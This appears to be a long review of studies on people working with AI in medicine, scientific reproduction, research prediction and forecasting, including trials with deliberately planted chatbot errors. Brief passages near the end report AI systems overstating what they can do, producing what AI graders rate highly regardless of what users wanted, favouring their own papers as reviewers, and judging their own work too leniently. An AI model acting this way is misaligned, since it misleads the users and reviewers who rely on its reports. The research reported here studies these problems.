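| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Feverish patients with correct antibiotic treatment, including none | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| Malaria drugs prescribed without a positive test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
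| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Young children diagnosed with malnutrition | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or admission to hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and several rest on small numbers. The tool did lower spending on antibiotics by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes with or without it, so doctors saved no time, unlike those who used Prof. Valmed.

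The trial's main measure was treatment failure, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups had a different mix of clinics. One large clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the other. The result is weak evidence of benefit because its direction depends on this adjustment.

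Korom and colleagues' figures on patients' health are also inconclusive. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said that they were not feeling better. This difference could be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

Neither study found that the tool's advice had injured anyone. A panel in Agweyu and colleagues' study reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. But the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

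### Why better notes may not have reached patients

Clinical officers often did not act on good advice. They followed only 20% of the 1,000 red alerts in full and 57% in part, and the panel judged their response unjustified in 72% of cases. This under-reliance is the opposite of what the rheumatology trial found.

Korom and colleagues found the same problem at first. In the first month, clinical officers with the tool ended visits with a red warning unresolved almost as often as colleagues without it would have, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then appointed experienced users at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinical officers how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group without the tool. Agweyu and colleagues used no such incentives because they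 wanted to measure the tool under ordinary conditions.

Some clinical officers in the trial's comparison group may also have learned from using the tool earlier, which would make its effect look smaller. Korom and colleagues' study, in the same network, ended only four days before the randomised trial began. In that study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinical officers who used the tool, which suggests that they learned to avoid the errors, or at least the omissions, that set it off.

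Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, which is the main obstacle to showing that a tool helps them. The failure rate is about 2%, so even a perfect tool could help only about one patient in 50 by this measure. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of that rate, which their results make unlikely. They estimate that detecting a modest fall in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

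## Doctors given wrong advice by a chatbot

In the trials described so far, doctors saw whatever advice the chatbot gave. Most of it was good, so few cases required a doctor to catch a serious mistake. To measure over-reliance directly, researchers put mistakes into the advice and see how often doctors repeat them.

### Errors planted in half the cases

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group in Lahore, which had found a large gain from GPT-4o among doctors trained to use it, ran such a trial in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. Like the doctors in the earlier trial, all had completed 20 hours of AI training. For each case, they could consult GPT-4o's recommendation or rely on ordinary reference sources.

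Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations given to the other half. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says a trained doctor should have been able to spot them. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from, using a scheme much like that of the 2024 American trial.

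| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the score was 14 points lower with the flawed advice, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7.

These averages understate the effect of an error, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the whole loss came from the other three, at about 28 points each. On the same assumption, doctors still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases. Some of them never saw the error, because only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician. The loss among those who read the flawed advice was therefore probably larger than 28 points.

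The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show that the doctors would have done better without the chatbot. In the Lahore group's earlier trial, doctors with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, compared with 73.3% for doctors in this trial with half of the advice flawed. The two trials are too different to compare directly, but the gap is a reason not to assume that the flawed-advice group was worse off than doctors with no AI.

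### Wrong information or trust in machines

The trial may show only the ordinary effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to machines. The researchers called their finding automation bias, which implies that people accept advice too easily because it comes from a machine. But they compared good and bad advice from the same chatbot and never varied the source. A doctor who read the same mistake in a colleague's referral letter might be misled just as often.

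Separating the two explanations would require two more groups, who would get the same texts but believe a human colleague had written them.

| | Sound advice | Advice with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors think a chatbot wrote it | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Doctors think a colleague wrote it | not tested | not tested |

If the score fell as far in the second row as in the first, the objection would be right. A larger fall in the first row would be evidence of a bias towards machines. Adding a fifth group with no advice would show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

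Experiments that vary the label on advice suggest that doctors are influenced by it whether they believe it comes from an AI or a human. In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment, doctors judged eight chest X-ray cases with advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy under both labels. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-written consultation advice as highly as a specialist's. They adopted the advice at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it had.

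Changing a label for an hour may miss some of what makes chatbots different, such as trust built up over months of use. *Augmentation or erosion?* also suggests that fluent, assured language may make people trust an answer more than it deserves, but found no study that had tested this directly. The trial therefore shows over-reliance, since doctors followed wrong advice, but not automation bias. This matters for choosing a remedy, because if wrong advice misleads doctors equally whatever its source, teaching them about chatbots' particular weaknesses may help less than making the advice more accurate.

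### If errors were rare

A doctor using a good model would rarely see three wrong recommendations in six. If only one in 20 were wrong, and each still lowered scores by 28 points, the average loss would be 1.4 points instead of 14. A trial would need about a hundred times as many doctors to measure this smaller loss with the same relative precision.

The harm from each error would probably change too. A doctor who notices a mistake in the second case may read the remaining advice more sceptically, while one who has just seen fifty sound recommendations may be easier to mislead.

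*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut trainees' accuracy from about 80% to 20%. For moderately and very experienced readers, accuracy was just over 80% when the suggestion was right, but fell to 25% and 46% respectively when it was wrong. The 30% error rate in those 40 cases was much higher than a hospital would accept.

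Another reason real errors may do less harm than planted ones is that a model tends to go wrong on difficult cases, which the doctor might also have got wrong without it. The Lahore researchers planted their errors in cases that doctors with sound advice diagnosed correctly nine times out of ten, so the flawed advice had many chances to turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one.

Some errors are also harder to notice because the AI leaves something out. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in a mammography study, radiologists handled false alarms well but were more likely to miss a cancer when the AI wrongly indicated there was none, because they searched the image less thoroughly. A chatbot that leaves a disease off its list may have a similar effect, but the trial did not set out to measure this.

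### A warning and a traffic light

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) tested two cues meant to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI advice. The 72 doctors in the study had received AI training, and all could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the six cases. Half of them also saw the cues.

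The first cue was a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, with a coloured signal. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the software based the signal on the average of three language models' confidence ratings for the recommendation. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

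| Signal | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | At or above its usual accuracy, but under 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real but could be small. This gain can't be compared directly with the 14-point loss in the first trial, because the marking also changed. The best first-choice diagnosis earned 18 points in the follow-up, according to Syfrah (2026), a site that lists clinical trials, and two in the first trial.

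The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so we can't tell from it whether the cues also made doctors doubt correct advice. If the cues had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, doctors gained an average of about 15 points on the three with flawed advice. If doctors rejected some sound advice because the light was orange, they gained more than that on the flawed cases and lost points on the sound ones. This is plausible because a green light required complete confidence from all three models, and much sound advice would fall short of that.

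If one recommendation in 20 were flawed, a gain of 15 points on the flawed ones would raise the average score by about 0.8 points. A loss of only 0.8 points on each sound recommendation would cancel that gain.

The signal may also work less well on mistakes a chatbot makes on its own. ChatGPT had not made the planted errors itself, so other models had a good chance of recognising them. Models often make the same mistakes as each other, and one of the three raters was the same model that had written the advice.

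### Whether the doctor sees the answer first

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues varied both when doctors saw an AI's suggestion and the type of explanation they received. They showed 153 primary care doctors 12 photographs of skin conditions and asked for up to three diagnoses for each. An image classifier, right about 79% of the time, gave its own suggestion. Some doctors answered before seeing it, and others saw it from the start.

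Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion before reaching their own diagnosis did worse when it was wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (led by Xu at Columbia DBMI) adds that doctors deferred to the suggestion most when it came with a chatbot's explanation. A doctor who has already reached a diagnosis can compare the AI's answer with it, whereas one who starts from the AI's answer may look mainly for signs that fit.

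The same deference helps when the AI is right. In the American trial that compared the two workflows, doctors did better on the final diagnosis and next steps when they saw the AI's list first. That chatbot scored well on its own, and nobody had planted errors in its advice. The better order depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much worse it is for the AI to introduce an error than for a doctor's own error to go uncorrected. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu's team leans towards asking the doctor for a diagnosis first and then using the AI to suggest other possibilities.

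### Explanations

Several kinds of explanation might help a doctor to catch an error. Xu and colleagues compared four versions of the AI's output:

- the predicted condition with a confidence level and no explanation
- a heat map of the parts of the photograph that influenced the prediction
- similar photographs of the same condition
- a written explanation by a chatbot, GPT-4V

The doctors improved most when they saw only the AI's prediction and least when they saw the chatbot's explanation. Their accuracy stayed steady when the AI was wrong, even with a persuasive explanation, while medical students doing the same task deferred to the AI more. The researchers conclude that experienced doctors check an explanation against what they already know.

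The doctors may have withstood wrong advice partly because the task was hard. Without AI, they put the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases, so they had few correct answers to abandon. They could also add the AI's suggestion to their list of three without giving up their own.

In a second experiment, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The chatbot's explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 points for the AI's prediction alone. Because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images, the explanations still produced the larger average gain, 7.7 points against 4.8. The prediction alone would have been better on average only if the AI had been wrong on more than about 42% of images.

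Citations affect specialists in a similar way. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors answered, saw the answer and cited sources of an AI assistant called CORA, rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so doctors did better with CORA than without it, but not as well as CORA alone.

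| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | None did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor held firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. This is the study's most worrying result, but when a citation seemed supportive, doctors also rejected correct advice 28 times, nearly twice as often as they accepted wrong advice. Trusting such citations was also reasonable, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most doctors thought a citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others.

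The experiment cannot show that citations caused the doctors to switch, because every participant saw citations. A doctor who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, although Chanda and colleagues told participants to rate answers and sources separately.

The form of a written explanation also affects diagnostic accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, which summarises the results, advice that explained its reasoning step by step improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow a wrong answer. This is probably because radiologists can check each step against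 the scan and may find the one that is wrong, whereas a list gives them little to check.

Research outside medicine is less encouraging. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, review experiments in which explanations made people follow advice more often but no better at telling good advice from bad. They cite a meta-analysis that found explanations added no benefit over the AI's prediction alone. In their own experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that drew on photographs and technical specifications. Participants followed the advice more when they could see that the photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed, although agreement did not indicate that the advice was right.

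On this evidence, explanations help experts catch errors mainly when they contain claims the expert can check against the patient or the scan. Other explanations tend to make both right and wrong answers more convincing.

### Doctors who could see the results

All of these doctors judged the advice without learning whether it was right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether feedback about patients would correct misplaced trust. They ran two experiments with 223 doctors recruited online, 105 in the first and 118 in the second.

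Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In reality, the drug had the same effect in both groups. At the end, the doctors rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

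| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "barely sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

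In the first experiment, the label led doctors to withhold a useful drug. The average doctor left 13 of the 30 patients labelled insensitive untreated, but only three of the others. This meant about five fewer recoveries among those labelled insensitive. In the second experiment, the doctors wrongly believed both that the classification was valid and that the drug worked.

To judge the drug in the first experiment, doctors had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but those who gave it to 27 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients would have left themselves only three for comparison. The ratings for these patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which was also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The doctors may have paid attention to how many treated patients recovered and neglected how many would have recovered anyway. Vinas and colleagues call the resulting belief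 in a useless treatment an illusion of causality, which people also show without AI.

Doctors who viewed AI favourably were not significantly more likely to follow the classification, and neither were those who thought this system reliable. Vinas and colleagues measured these views only in the first experiment.

The objection to the Lahore trial applies here too, because no group received the same labels from a human expert. The disease and the drug were also invented, so the doctors had no medical knowledge of them to draw on, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues accept that following an official classification can be sensible in those circumstances, and that doctors learn to respect established protocols. But they argue that the doctors' final ratings should still have reflected the recoveries they had seen.

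## Scientists checking and predicting research results with AI

Some scientific judgements are easier to score than a diagnosis. A published number can be checked by rerunning the study's code on its data, and a prediction can be checked against the result of a finished experiment. Researchers have used such cases to measure how well scientists and AI check published work and predict results they have not yet seen.

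### Reproducing published papers

Checking a paper is slow and expensive. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of about $365 per study at ten leading economics journals. *PaperRepro* (2026) describes a project in which 347 researchers reproduced 110 social science papers. Checkers usually start with computational reproduction. They run the original code on the original data and compare the output with the published numbers, so a badly designed study can still pass.

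Brodeur and colleagues held seven one-day events between February and November 2024 to test whether ChatGPT could help researchers check results. They randomly assigned 103 teams, made up of 288 researchers from master's students to professors, to one of three ways of working. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to leave the work to ChatGPT. They uploaded the files but could not read the article, data or code themselves, and they could run only code that ChatGPT gave them.

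Each team had seven hours to work on one paper from economics, political science or psychology. It had to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding survives other reasonable choices. The organisers had already reproduced the chosen results with only small fixes, such as changing file paths. They also included papers with coding errors that they knew about but had not made public. They counted an error as major if it could affect the paper's claims, as a wrongly built key variable could.

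| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 31 (94%) | 32 (91%) | 13 (37%) |
| Average minutes to reproduce, if successful | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

ChatGPT did not make teams faster or more successful at reproducing results. The human-only teams nearly always succeeded, which left little room for improvement. The assisted teams did much worse at finding major errors. After adjustment, they found about one fewer per team (confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7).

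That result is less solid than the reproduction rates. A few teams found many errors and most found few, and without adjustment the difference is only just significant. Human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than every other group, so part of the gap may come from them. The assisted teams also missed a larger share of the known errors than the human-only teams, but only by 4 percentage points, which could be chance.

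No group was good at finding errors. The average team missed about 85% of the known errors, and the study's figures imply that human-only teams missed nearly 80%. A journal that relies on three researchers checking for a day will therefore miss most coding errors, with or without AI.

Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people with ChatGPT may have felt less responsible for the result. In focus groups, members of assisted teams said they gave ChatGPT small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, and did the thinking themselves. They already knew the study's results, so their accounts are weak evidence. Someone who gets the code running with ChatGPT's help may also have less reason to read it line by line, which is how people notice a wrongly merged dataset.

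The 37% doesn't measure AI working alone, because people in the AI-led teams relayed messages to and from a chatbot. The teams reported invented reasoning, long debugging loops and conversations that exceeded the model's memory. Brodeur and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound. They think automatic checks could already be useful for papers that nobody would otherwise check.

### Newer systems on the same task

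Coding agents run code and read the error messages themselves, so they no longer need a person to pass those messages on. The system in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) writes code, runs it and sends any error or mismatch back to the model for another attempt. According to the paper, the remaining difficulty is that authors leave some choices unstated, such as how they treated missing values or whom they dropped from the sample.

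The title of *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) states its main finding. Agents have also done so well on CORE-Bench, a standard test of computational reproduction, that *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) discusses what to measure next. It includes a small randomised study, the closest thing to a repeat of the 2024 events with a newer model. Five evaluators reproduced results from 20 machine learning and social science papers, with and without an agent running GPT-5.4. All five were also authors on the study, and only two of the papers were chosen on the grounds that earlier checkers had found them less than perfectly reproducible. The design suits measuring how much an agent speeds up reproduction, but the study is too small to settle whether people who work with one overlook more errors, which was the worrying result in 2024.

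An agent can reproduce a result without detecting that it is wrong. If it runs flawed code successfully, it gets the same flawed number, and a reproduction benchmark scores that as a success.

### Predicting what an experiment found

BrainBench tests prediction rather than checking. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 2023 abstracts from the Journal of Neuroscience and made a second version of each with a different result. For example, the altered version might give a brain region a different role or describe a fall in activity where the study had found a rise. The background and methods stayed the same, and the task was to pick the real abstract.

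The 171 human experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, chose a version and rated their confidence. For the models, Luo and colleagues calculated each version's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model, based on the probability it assigns to each successive word. They counted the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice and the size of the difference as its confidence.

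The experts averaged 63.4% and the models 81.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about a given case reached only 66.2%.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts during training. Accuracy dropped sharply when the models saw only the sentences that differed, so they were also using the background and methods, not relying only on whether a sentence read oddly. They do not necessarily read as a neuroscientist does, though, since *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on backwards text also did very well on BrainBench.

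Experts and models also found different cases difficult. The correlation in case difficulty was only 0.15 between experts and a model, compared with 0.75 between two models. An expert who is less accurate than a model could therefore still have information that the model lacks.

### Merging two answers by confidence

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, looked for a way to use that knowledge. In their method, a formula makes the decision, so neither the expert nor the model sees the other's answer.

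1. Call the two abstracts A and B. Each judge picks one and gives a confidence.
2. Write each answer as a signed number, with a plus for A and a minus for B. An expert who picks B with a confidence of 0.3 becomes −0.3.
3. Multiply each number by a weight for that judge and add the results, together with a constant that corrects any overall tilt towards A or B.
4. Convert the total into a probability that A is the real abstract, using *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). If *p* is above 50%, the team's answer is A.

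Logistic regression, a standard technique, sets the weights using other cases whose answers are known. A judge who is often right, and who tends to be more confident when right, gets a large weight. Yáñez and colleagues tested the rule by leaving out one case at a time, fitting the weights on the rest and then predicting the missing case.

Suppose the model's weight is 2, the expert's is 1 and the constant is 0. In both rows below, the model picks A and the expert picks B.

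| | Model | Expert | Total | Probability of A | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sure, expert hesitant | +0.8 | −0.3 | 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3 | 79% | A |
| Model hesitant, expert sure | +0.2 | −0.9 | 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 | 38% | B |

Confidence also matters in this example. If every answer had a confidence of 1, the total would be 2 − 1 = 1 in both rows, and the expert would never change the outcome.

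The expert, though the weaker judge, helps because experts are right more often when they are more confident. Experts in this study were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low, 67% when it was moderate and 82% when it was high. When a confident expert disagrees with an answer the model was unsure about, that is a good reason to drop the answer. A hesitant expert does little damage because the formula gives their answer little weight. For the combination to help, the expert and the model must also make different mistakes, like the doctor and the AI in the 100 imagined cases.

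Yáñez and colleagues tested all seven combinations of one to three models from Meta's Llama 2 family, and adding an expert improved each one. When they removed the confidence ratings, the improvement was no longer reliable. On a separate task, identifying objects in distorted photographs, teams that included a person still beat machine-only teams when confidence ratings were removed, though by a smaller margin, so much of the gain there came from pooling the answers.

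This is one of the clearest cases of synergy so far, but Yáñez and colleagues chose favourable conditions. They used models that were not the best on BrainBench and test cases with a smaller gap between models and experts, because combining judgments adds little when one partner is much stronger. If the expert's and the model's errors are unrelated, a confident expert who is right 82% of the time should overrule the model only when the model's chance of being right is below 82%. This happens less often with better models. Setting the rule's weights also requires past cases with known answers, which take longer to collect for forecasts of world events.

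### Current models doing research

The models in these prediction studies date from around 2023. Current ones are far stronger, but choosing between two abstracts is not among the hardest parts of research. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI asked whether AI could yet automate AI research and development, and answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In a November 2026 commentary, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

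*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes an experiment that tested AI agents on complete research projects. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, but they soon dropped them based on poor data and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

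### What a preference for its own work means for an AI reviewer

AI tools now review papers as well as help write them, so a journal may use a model to judge a paper that the same model helped write. If the model is biased toward its own output, it could rank that paper above a better one written by a person. This would happen more often as AI writes more submissions, which is also when journals most want help with reviewing.

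Asking several copies of the model would not fix the problem, because they would share the preference. An author also learns little from a favourable review by the model that drafted the paper. Counting that review as separate evidence repeats the mistake of the radiologists who treated an AI's reading of a shadow as independent of their own. A model from another company might be a more neutral reviewer, but editors rarely know which tool an author used.

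A study at Carnegie Mellon University shows how hard it is to rule out such a bias. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, nine AI systems each worked on 15 open scientific problems, and GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 resulting papers. It found 21 that broke none of its rules on scientific integrity, 11 of which it had written itself. GPT-6 Astra may well have done the best work, but human scientists agreed with its judgments of scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases, so it could also have favoured its own papers.

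A model can still find faults in its own work. In the experiment with the two unpublished papers, the agents' AI reviews raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. In ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance, but it was too lenient, mostly returning "weak reject" for work that the experts rejected outright. When outside review tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. They also tended to answer criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

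AI reviewers therefore look more useful for listing possible faults, which a person can check, than for deciding which paper is better. An editor who wants them to rank papers could first give them pairs that experts have already ranked and count how often they choose the worse paper because a machine wrote it. The editor would need to repeat this test with each new model. Writing tools may also adapt to the reviewer. Zvi considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

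### Novices who cannot tell when the model is right

Checking AI's work is harder still for people without training in the subject. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology tasks to people with little or no laboratory experience. Some could use several leading models from 2025, while others had only the internet. Average accuracy was about 5% without the models and just over 17% with them. The paper's headline figure of "4.16×" is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with the models.

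On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who used it. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so over-reliance was not the main cause of this gap. Most tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, but they lacked the knowledge to check well. Novices using the models were also overconfident, scoring only about 45% when they said they were completely certain.

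The clearest exception was a set of very hard exam questions, on which novices with the models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The difference may not reflect synergy, because a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting answers early.

### Too few people to check the papers

If novices often do best by handing in the model's answer unchanged, reviewers will receive work that its author cannot vouch for. Experienced researchers can run into a similar problem. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Farach et al. (2026) asked teams to write an empirical paper using chatbots and coding agents. The teams produced material faster than they could evaluate it together, and each member's private sessions with the AI made it harder for the others to follow the work. The study was a pilot, and Farach et al.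 present these patterns as suggestive.

Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that papers produced almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to those at major conferences, are becoming more frequent in theoretical computer science. Feige also expects AI to make reviewing faster and better, and wants conferences to rethink their role.

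The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors an optional, one-time automated review for its 2026 meeting, which might catch mistakes before human reviewers saw the paper. David Woodruff, one of the organisers, explained the experiment in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, a guest post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. One reader asked Aaronson whether he had tried the tool on the bogus solutions to famous problems that people send him. That would be a good test because those solutions are already known to be wrong, as were the errors that researchers planted in the chatbot advice they gave to doctors.

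The rules for 2027 address a different problem, that authors may not understand their own papers even when the papers are correct. The conference's programme committee (2026), in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules limit each person to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so a careless paper can hurt its authors' reputations. Each paper also needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

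The video requirement shifts some work from reviewers to authors. Watching an explanation takes a reviewer far less time than checking a long proof, and an author who has not followed the argument will struggle to explain it well. But reviewers still have to check the proofs, because a fluent speaker could rehearse a script that a model wrote, and an author who understands an argument may still have missed a mistake in it.

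## Forecasters and analysts working with AI

An AI's training data may contain the results of a finished experiment but cannot contain the outcome of a future event, so a good forecast cannot come from memory.

### A helpful assistant and a deliberately bad one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six numbers for the end of December. These included the price of a dollar in roubles, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea, and Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each got one of three chatbots at random.

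| Assistant | Model | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasting | GPT-4-Turbo | Start from how often similar things have happened, adjust for current circumstances, state the uncertainty |
| Overconfident | GPT-4-Turbo | Neglect how often similar things have happened, and be overconfident |
| Control | DaVinci-003, a much weaker model | Help, but give no forecasts |

People had to consult the chatbot at least once but could ignore what it told them.

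The six questions have different units, so the researchers put the errors on a common scale, where lower scores are better. They took the gap between each forecast and the true number, reduced the most extreme gaps, and divided by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. If that standard deviation were 20 roubles, a forecast 10 roubles off would score 0.5.

| | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
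|---|---|---|
| Superforecasting assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Control assistant | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Errors were 24% lower with the superforecasting assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the overconfident assistant. The difference between the two assistants could be due to chance.

The overconfident assistant improved people's forecasts, which is surprising because its own were poor. When the researchers asked it directly, it forecast nearly six times as many migrants as arrived, and it was less accurate than the superforecasting assistant on all six questions. Schoenegger and colleagues think people gained from discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model, whatever its biases. Another, simpler explanation is that even a poor estimate prevents a wild guess if it is roughly the right size. Few people know how many commercial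 flights operate worldwide in a day. The overconfident assistant's estimate was 46% too high, but the people using it had an average error of 0.03 on that question, against 0.39 in the control group. On the rouble, whose current price anyone could look up, they did slightly worse than the control group.

The Bitcoin question made the two assistants harder to compare. Some participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars, a far smaller number. Users of the overconfident assistant gave much higher answers and so came closer to the correct figure. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant cut errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers dropped the question only after seeing the data, so a new experiment would have to confirm that the quality of the advice mattered.

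A bigger limitation is that the control group used a weak AI assistant, DaVinci-003, so nobody forecast without AI. The 24% and 28% gains therefore compare one AI with another. If DaVinci-003 distracted or misled its users, these figures overstate what GPT-4-Turbo added, and if it helped them, the figures understate it. Schoenegger and colleagues chose this design so that every group would put in similar effort. They concede that it does not rule out AI having made people forecast worse than they would have alone, though they think this unlikely. They also did not score the AI's own forecasts on the scale they used for people, so their results cannot show synergy.

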